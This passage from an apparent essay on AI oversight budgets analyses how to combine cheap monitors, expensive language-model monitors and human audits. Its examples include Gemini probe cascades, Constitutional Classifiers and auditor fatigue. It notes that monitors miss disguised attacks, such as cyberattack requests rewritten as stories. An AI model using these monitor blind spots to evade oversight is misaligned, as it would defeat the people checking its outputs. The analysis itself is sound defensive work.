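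$$\lambda\big[1-c-pt-(1-p)f\big]>p(1-t).$$

The left side is the value of the budget saved, and the right side is the number of harmful outputs the monitor wrongly clears. If the best alternative is to audit more of the same group, $\lambda=p$ and the condition reduces to the simpler rule.

### Five ways to spend 200 units

The table compares five plans for the 10,000 outputs, assuming that A and B make independent errors.

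| Plan | Units spent on calls | Units spent on audits | Average catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit at random | 0 | 200 | 0.4 |
| Run B on random outputs and audit its flags | 139 | 61 | 5.0 |
| Run A on everything and audit its flags | 50 | 150 | 8.5 |
| Run A on everything, then B on A's flags; audit double flags, then outputs that A flagged and B cleared | 61 | 139 | 11.6 |
| The same, but spend the remainder on B calls for outputs that A cleared | 149 | 51 | 12.1 |

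In the second plan, each output uses on average $0.05+0.0018+0.01996\approx0.072$ units of the budget, including the audit if B flags it. The budget covers about 2,787 outputs, each with 0.0018 expected catches, for a total of 5.0.

Running A on everything costs 50 units. It flags 12 harmful outputs and about 200 harmless ones, and the remaining 150 audits catch

$$12\times\frac{150}{211.6}\approx8.5.$$

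Although A misses more harmful outputs than B, it does better here because ten calls to A cost the same as one to B. A call is wasted if nobody can audit the flag it raises, so the designer could do slightly better by running A on only 7,645 outputs. That leaves enough money to audit every flag and raises the number of harmful outputs caught to 9.2.

The fourth plan runs B on the 212 outputs that A flags, which costs 10.6 units. Of these, B also flags about 10.8 harmful outputs and 4 harmless ones. After auditing the outputs that both monitors flagged, the designer has spent $50+10.6+14.8=75.4$ units and caught 10.8 harmful outputs. This is already more than the designer would catch by spending the whole budget on A followed by audits.

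The last two plans differ only in how they spend the remaining 124.6 units. A flagged and B cleared about 197 outputs, including 1.2 harmful ones. Auditing as many of these as possible adds

$$1.2\times\frac{124.6}{196.8}\approx0.8$$

catches. Alternatively, the designer can run B on outputs that A cleared. Only 8 of these 9,788 outputs are harmful, or 0.08%, so each call yields about 0.00074 catches and costs about 0.071 units with its possible audit. The money covers about 1,762 outputs and adds 1.3 catches.

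An output that A cleared is less than a seventh as likely to be harmful as one that A flagged and B cleared. Running B on the first output is still a better use of money than auditing the second, because a B call costs a twentieth as much as an audit and B hasn't checked the first output yet.

This choice depends on B's price. If a call to B cost 0.15 units instead of 0.05, the designer would catch more by spending the remainder on audits of outputs that A flagged and B cleared. The fourth plan would then catch 11.4 and the fifth 11.2. The two plans catch the same number when a call to B costs about 0.10. If B also raised half of A's false alarms, the fifth plan would catch 11.1 at the original prices, because the designer would have to audit many more outputs that both monitors flagged.

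### Choosing the next call after each reading

With more monitors, the designer has to decide after each reading whether to audit the output, drop it or choose another monitor to call. Chen and Al Kontar (2025), in *Online Learning of Optimal Sequential Testing Policies*, describe this kind of problem for product inspections and medical tests. If the joint distribution of the test results is known, the designer can calculate the best policy exactly by treating the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choices.

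The calculation works backwards from the last decision. Suppose a unit of budget catches about 0.011 harmful outputs in its best alternative use. If both monitors have already run, an output is worth auditing when its chance of being harmful exceeds 1.1%. This is true of outputs that both monitors flagged (73%) and those that only B flagged (3.5%), but not of those that only A flagged (0.6%). When only A has run, the designer should call B on the outputs that A flagged and drop the ones it cleared. Before either has run, calling A first and calling B first are equally good, so the designer can mix the two to spend exactly the whole budget.

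That mixture runs B directly on about 1,940 outputs and uses A followed by B on the rest. It catches 12.2 harmful outputs on average, the most any plan can achieve with these two monitors. The fifth plan catches slightly fewer because it runs A on about 1,760 outputs and then runs B on them anyway.

The exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Each yes-or-no monitor can have flagged an output, cleared it or not yet run, so ten monitors give $3^{10}=59{,}049$ combinations. A common shortcut is a greedy rule, which picks whichever test looks best now. *Greedy Approximation Algorithms for Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2021) scores each test by how well it narrows down the possibilities and picks the one with the highest score per unit of cost. *Learning Diagnostic Policies from Examples by Systematic Search* (2012) describes a version for medical diagnosis that runs a test only if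 its price plus the expected cost of a wrong diagnosis afterwards is lower than the expected cost of diagnosing immediately.

*An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) explains that a rule like this assumes the decision maker will act right after the next test. It can therefore reject a sequence of tests that is worthwhile as a whole. Suppose the designer could use the budget elsewhere to catch one harmful output for every 10 units. An audit would then be worthwhile only if the chance of harm exceeded 10%. A flag from A alone raises that chance to 5.7%, and a flag from B alone raises it to 8.3%. Neither flag alone justifies an audit, so the greedy rule makes no calls. But running A, then running B on the outputs A flags, catches one harmful output for every 7 units.

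Greedy rules can also put tests in a very expensive order. *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026) studies how to find out whether enough of a system's tests pass. It constructs cases where sorting tests by a ratio of cost to probability makes testing arbitrarily many times more expensive than the best order. A better shortcut is to compare longer sequences. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) does this for language models that answer questions. At each step, its method compares stopping with running the next model, the next two, and so on. This would avoid the mistake with A and B, because it considers the pair together.

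All these methods require knowing how the monitors' readings are related. A designer who is still learning this can't see what a monitor would have found on an output that skipped it. Chen and Al Kontar prove that the total loss from learning over $T$ outputs grows at least in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt T$ in the usual version of the problem, where every reading is visible. A simple method nearly achieves the best possible growth rate. It runs every monitor on an initial batch of outputs, estimates how the readings are related, and then fixes a policy.

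### The cost of the whole path

A sequence such as A, then B, then an audit is a *cascade*: each costlier check runs only on outputs that a cheaper one selected. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, analyse cascades of language models in which a cheap model tries to answer each question and passes it on if a check rejects the answer. If the first stage costs $c_A$ and settles a share $a$ of cases, and the second costs $c_B$, the average cost is

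$$c_A+(1-a)c_B.$$

This is less than the cost of always using the second stage when $a>c_A/c_B$. Monitor A clears 97.9% of outputs, so by this test it is worth running before B if it costs less than 0.049 units. But the test ignores the harmful outputs that A wrongly clears. When we also count catches and audits, A followed by B beats B alone on a 200-unit budget only if A costs less than about 0.041 units.

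With three or more stages, comparing neighbouring stages can be misleading even about cost. In one of Elbakoury and colleagues' examples, the stages cost 1, 2 and 100. The first settles 10% of cases and the second settles another 80%, but the second can't settle the cases that the first does. The average cost is

$$1+0.9\times2+0.1\times100=12.8.$$

The first stage fails the two-stage test because it settles only 10% of cases and costs half as much as the second stage. Yet removing it raises the average cost to $2+0.2\times100=22$. Every case it settles saves a call costing 2 and another costing 100, but the two-stage test includes only the saving of 2.

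A cheap cascade can also contain a useless stage. If the first stage settles nothing and the second settles 99% of cases, the average cost is 4, far below the cost of 100 for sending everything to the last stage. Removing the first stage would still lower the average to 3. Comparing the cost and catches of the whole path with and without a stage is a reliable test of whether the stage is useful.

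These calculations should use the costs of the cases that reach each stage. Difficult cases are often longer, and language model providers charge by length. Elbakoury and colleagues consider a system that sends 2% of requests to a model that costs 25 times as much. If all requests are equally long, the system costs about a seventeenth as much as sending everything to the expensive model. If the 2% are 100 times longer than the others, it saves less than a third of that cost. Monitors of AI agents could have the same problem if long transcripts are more likely to look suspicious.

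In a two-stage monitoring system, the cheaper first stage often accounts for most of the cost because it runs on everything. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports the costs of a two-stage system that Anthropic built to detect requests for help with weapons such as chemical and biological ones. The first stage cost about a third as much per call as the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic, yet it accounted for about 77% of the total cost. A later version used a *probe* as its first stage, a small classifier that reads the internal calculations of the AI model it monitors. The model has to do those calculations anyway, so running the probe costs very little. The new system, which also changed the second stage, cost about an eighth as much as the earlier one.

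Cascades don't always help, though. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) tested two ways of adding a second check to a probe for unsafe combinations of images and text. Running the check on inputs that the probe flagged lowered the false-positive rate to between 0% and 1.1%, but caught fewer unsafe inputs than the probe alone. Running it on inputs that the probe cleared meant checking over 90% of traffic, and the result was still worse than using the better of the two monitors alone. The fifth plan avoids checking most of the traffic by running B on only 18% of the outputs that A cleared.

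### A test on Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether a probe could replace most calls to a language-model monitor. They wanted to detect when users asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on about 3,200 examples and tested them on nine kinds of prompts, including ordinary coding requests, harmless security questions, very long prompts and attacks rewritten as stories. They trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on separate validation data.

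They combined the error rates into one weighted average, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a harmless security question counted less than half as much as a missed attack. The table gives this average for the probe they selected and for three Gemini models they prompted to act as monitors, along with some of the individual rates.

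| Monitor | Weighted error | Short attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Short harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 8.6% | 20.7% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 16.0% | 33.9% | 6.7% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 8.6% | 42.5% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 11.4% | 41.8% | 25.5% |

The probe performed nearly as well as the larger models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It was weakest on disguised attacks, missing twice as many as Flash did.

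The researchers then built a cascade with two thresholds. The probe cleared prompts that scored below the lower threshold and flagged those above the upper one, and the language model decided the rest. To find good thresholds, they started by sending every prompt to the language model, then gradually shifted the prompts with the lowest and highest scores to the probe. At each step, they moved whichever threshold added less error per language model call avoided. This greedy method works because the decisions at the two ends don't affect each other, and because it first smooths each end's error curve by allowing random mixtures of thresholds.

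The best combination of the probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Sending more prompts to Flash than this combination did increased the error, because Flash misclassified some prompts that the probe had classified correctly. Flash was also a better second stage than the more expensive Pro at every level of spending, even though the cost estimate for Pro left out its reasoning tokens.

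The saving is more certain than the improvement in accuracy. The confidence intervals overlap at most levels of spending, and the researchers drew the cascade's results by trying different thresholds on the test data, which can make the best one look too good. The paper also gives two figures for the share of prompts the best cascade sent to Flash, 8% and about 3%. If all prompts cost the same, a fiftieth of the cost would mean sending only 2%, so the prompts sent to Flash may have been shorter than average.

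The study has other limits as an example for audits. It covered one kind of misuse and only the prompts, not the AI's responses. The researchers say their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the monitor. The language model's decision was final, so the results show how to reduce the number of monitor calls but not how many audits the remaining flags would need.

### When the expensive check is wrong

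The Gemini cascade used the language model when the probe's score was inconclusive, but a call is valuable only if it is likely to correct a mistake. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from a test of monitors for high-stakes conversations. In the first, the probe correctly rated a routine report on a wrist scan as low stakes, but its score was uncertain enough to trigger a call to a larger model, which got it wrong. In the second, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The probe rated this as low stakes with high confidence, so an uncertainty rule made no call, although the larger model would have corrected the error.

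Pona and colleagues trained a second probe to predict how much each call would improve the verdict. They compared it with a rule that always sends a fixed share of conversations, the most uncertain ones, to the larger model. When up to 35% of conversations could go to a strong model, the new method was right 2.8 percentage points more often.

Another test used a weak model that was less accurate overall than the original probe. The new method called this model on only about 35% of conversations, even when the budget allowed far more, because further calls did not improve the results. A rule that sent every conversation to the weak model and accepted its verdicts was only as accurate as the weak model. Leaving part of the budget unspent can therefore be best when the model being called is unreliable. These tests used balanced data sets and about 1,600 test conversations, so they don't show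 how large the gains would be when harm is rare.

Human auditors also make mistakes. If they miss one in five harmful outputs, regardless of how the designer chose which outputs to audit, every plan catches a fifth fewer and the marginal rule stays the same, but the best use of spare money changes. Of the 15 outputs that both A and B flag, about six would pass the first audit, and 35% of those would be harmful. If a second auditor's misses were independent of the first's, re-auditing these six would catch about 1.7 more harmful outputs, over 30 times as many per unit spent as running B on outputs that A cleared.

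Auditors can also mistakenly judge harmless outputs to be harmful. If this happens in 1% of audits of harmless outputs, 200 random audits would produce an average of two false findings and only 0.4 correct ones. The fifth plan audits about 39 harmless outputs, so it would produce about 0.4 false findings and 12.1 correct ones. When false findings are harmful, monitor calls are worth more than the marginal rule implies.

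### Delay and tired reviewers

A cascade takes time because each call waits for the one before it. If the designer holds back an email or a payment until the checks finish, the delay is part of the call's cost. Suppose waiting for B does as much damage as spending 0.10 units. B's full cost is then 0.15, which is enough to reverse the choice between the fourth and fifth plans if waiting for an audit does no damage. Running A and B at the same time would be faster, but it would require spending units on B for every output, including the 98% that A clears.

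Ranking also causes delay, because the designer has to collect a batch of outputs before choosing the most suspicious ones. Pona and colleagues avoid this by setting a threshold in advance, so the system can decide on each conversation as it arrives. If outputs take effect immediately, a fast monitor might stop harm that an audit could only reveal afterwards.

Audits have hidden costs as well, such as the reviewer fatigue that *Oversight Has a Capacity* models. Suppose an audit's full cost, including fatigue and waiting, is $k$ units instead of one. The marginal rule becomes

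$$c<k(1-p)(t-f),$$

where $c$ now includes the cost of waiting for the call. If $k$ is 1.5, a call is worth 50% more than before, and B remains the better use of the spare money until its cost reaches about 0.15 units instead of 0.10.

A fixed $k$ is only an approximation, because the hundredth audit of the day is probably more tiring than the fifth. Fatigue favours plans with fewer audits. Running A on everything and auditing its flags takes 150 audits, of which about one in 18 finds harm, while the fifth plan takes 51, of which nearly one in four does. To estimate the effect of fatigue on a team, the designer could mix known harmful outputs into the reviewers' work and measure how the share they miss changes over the day.
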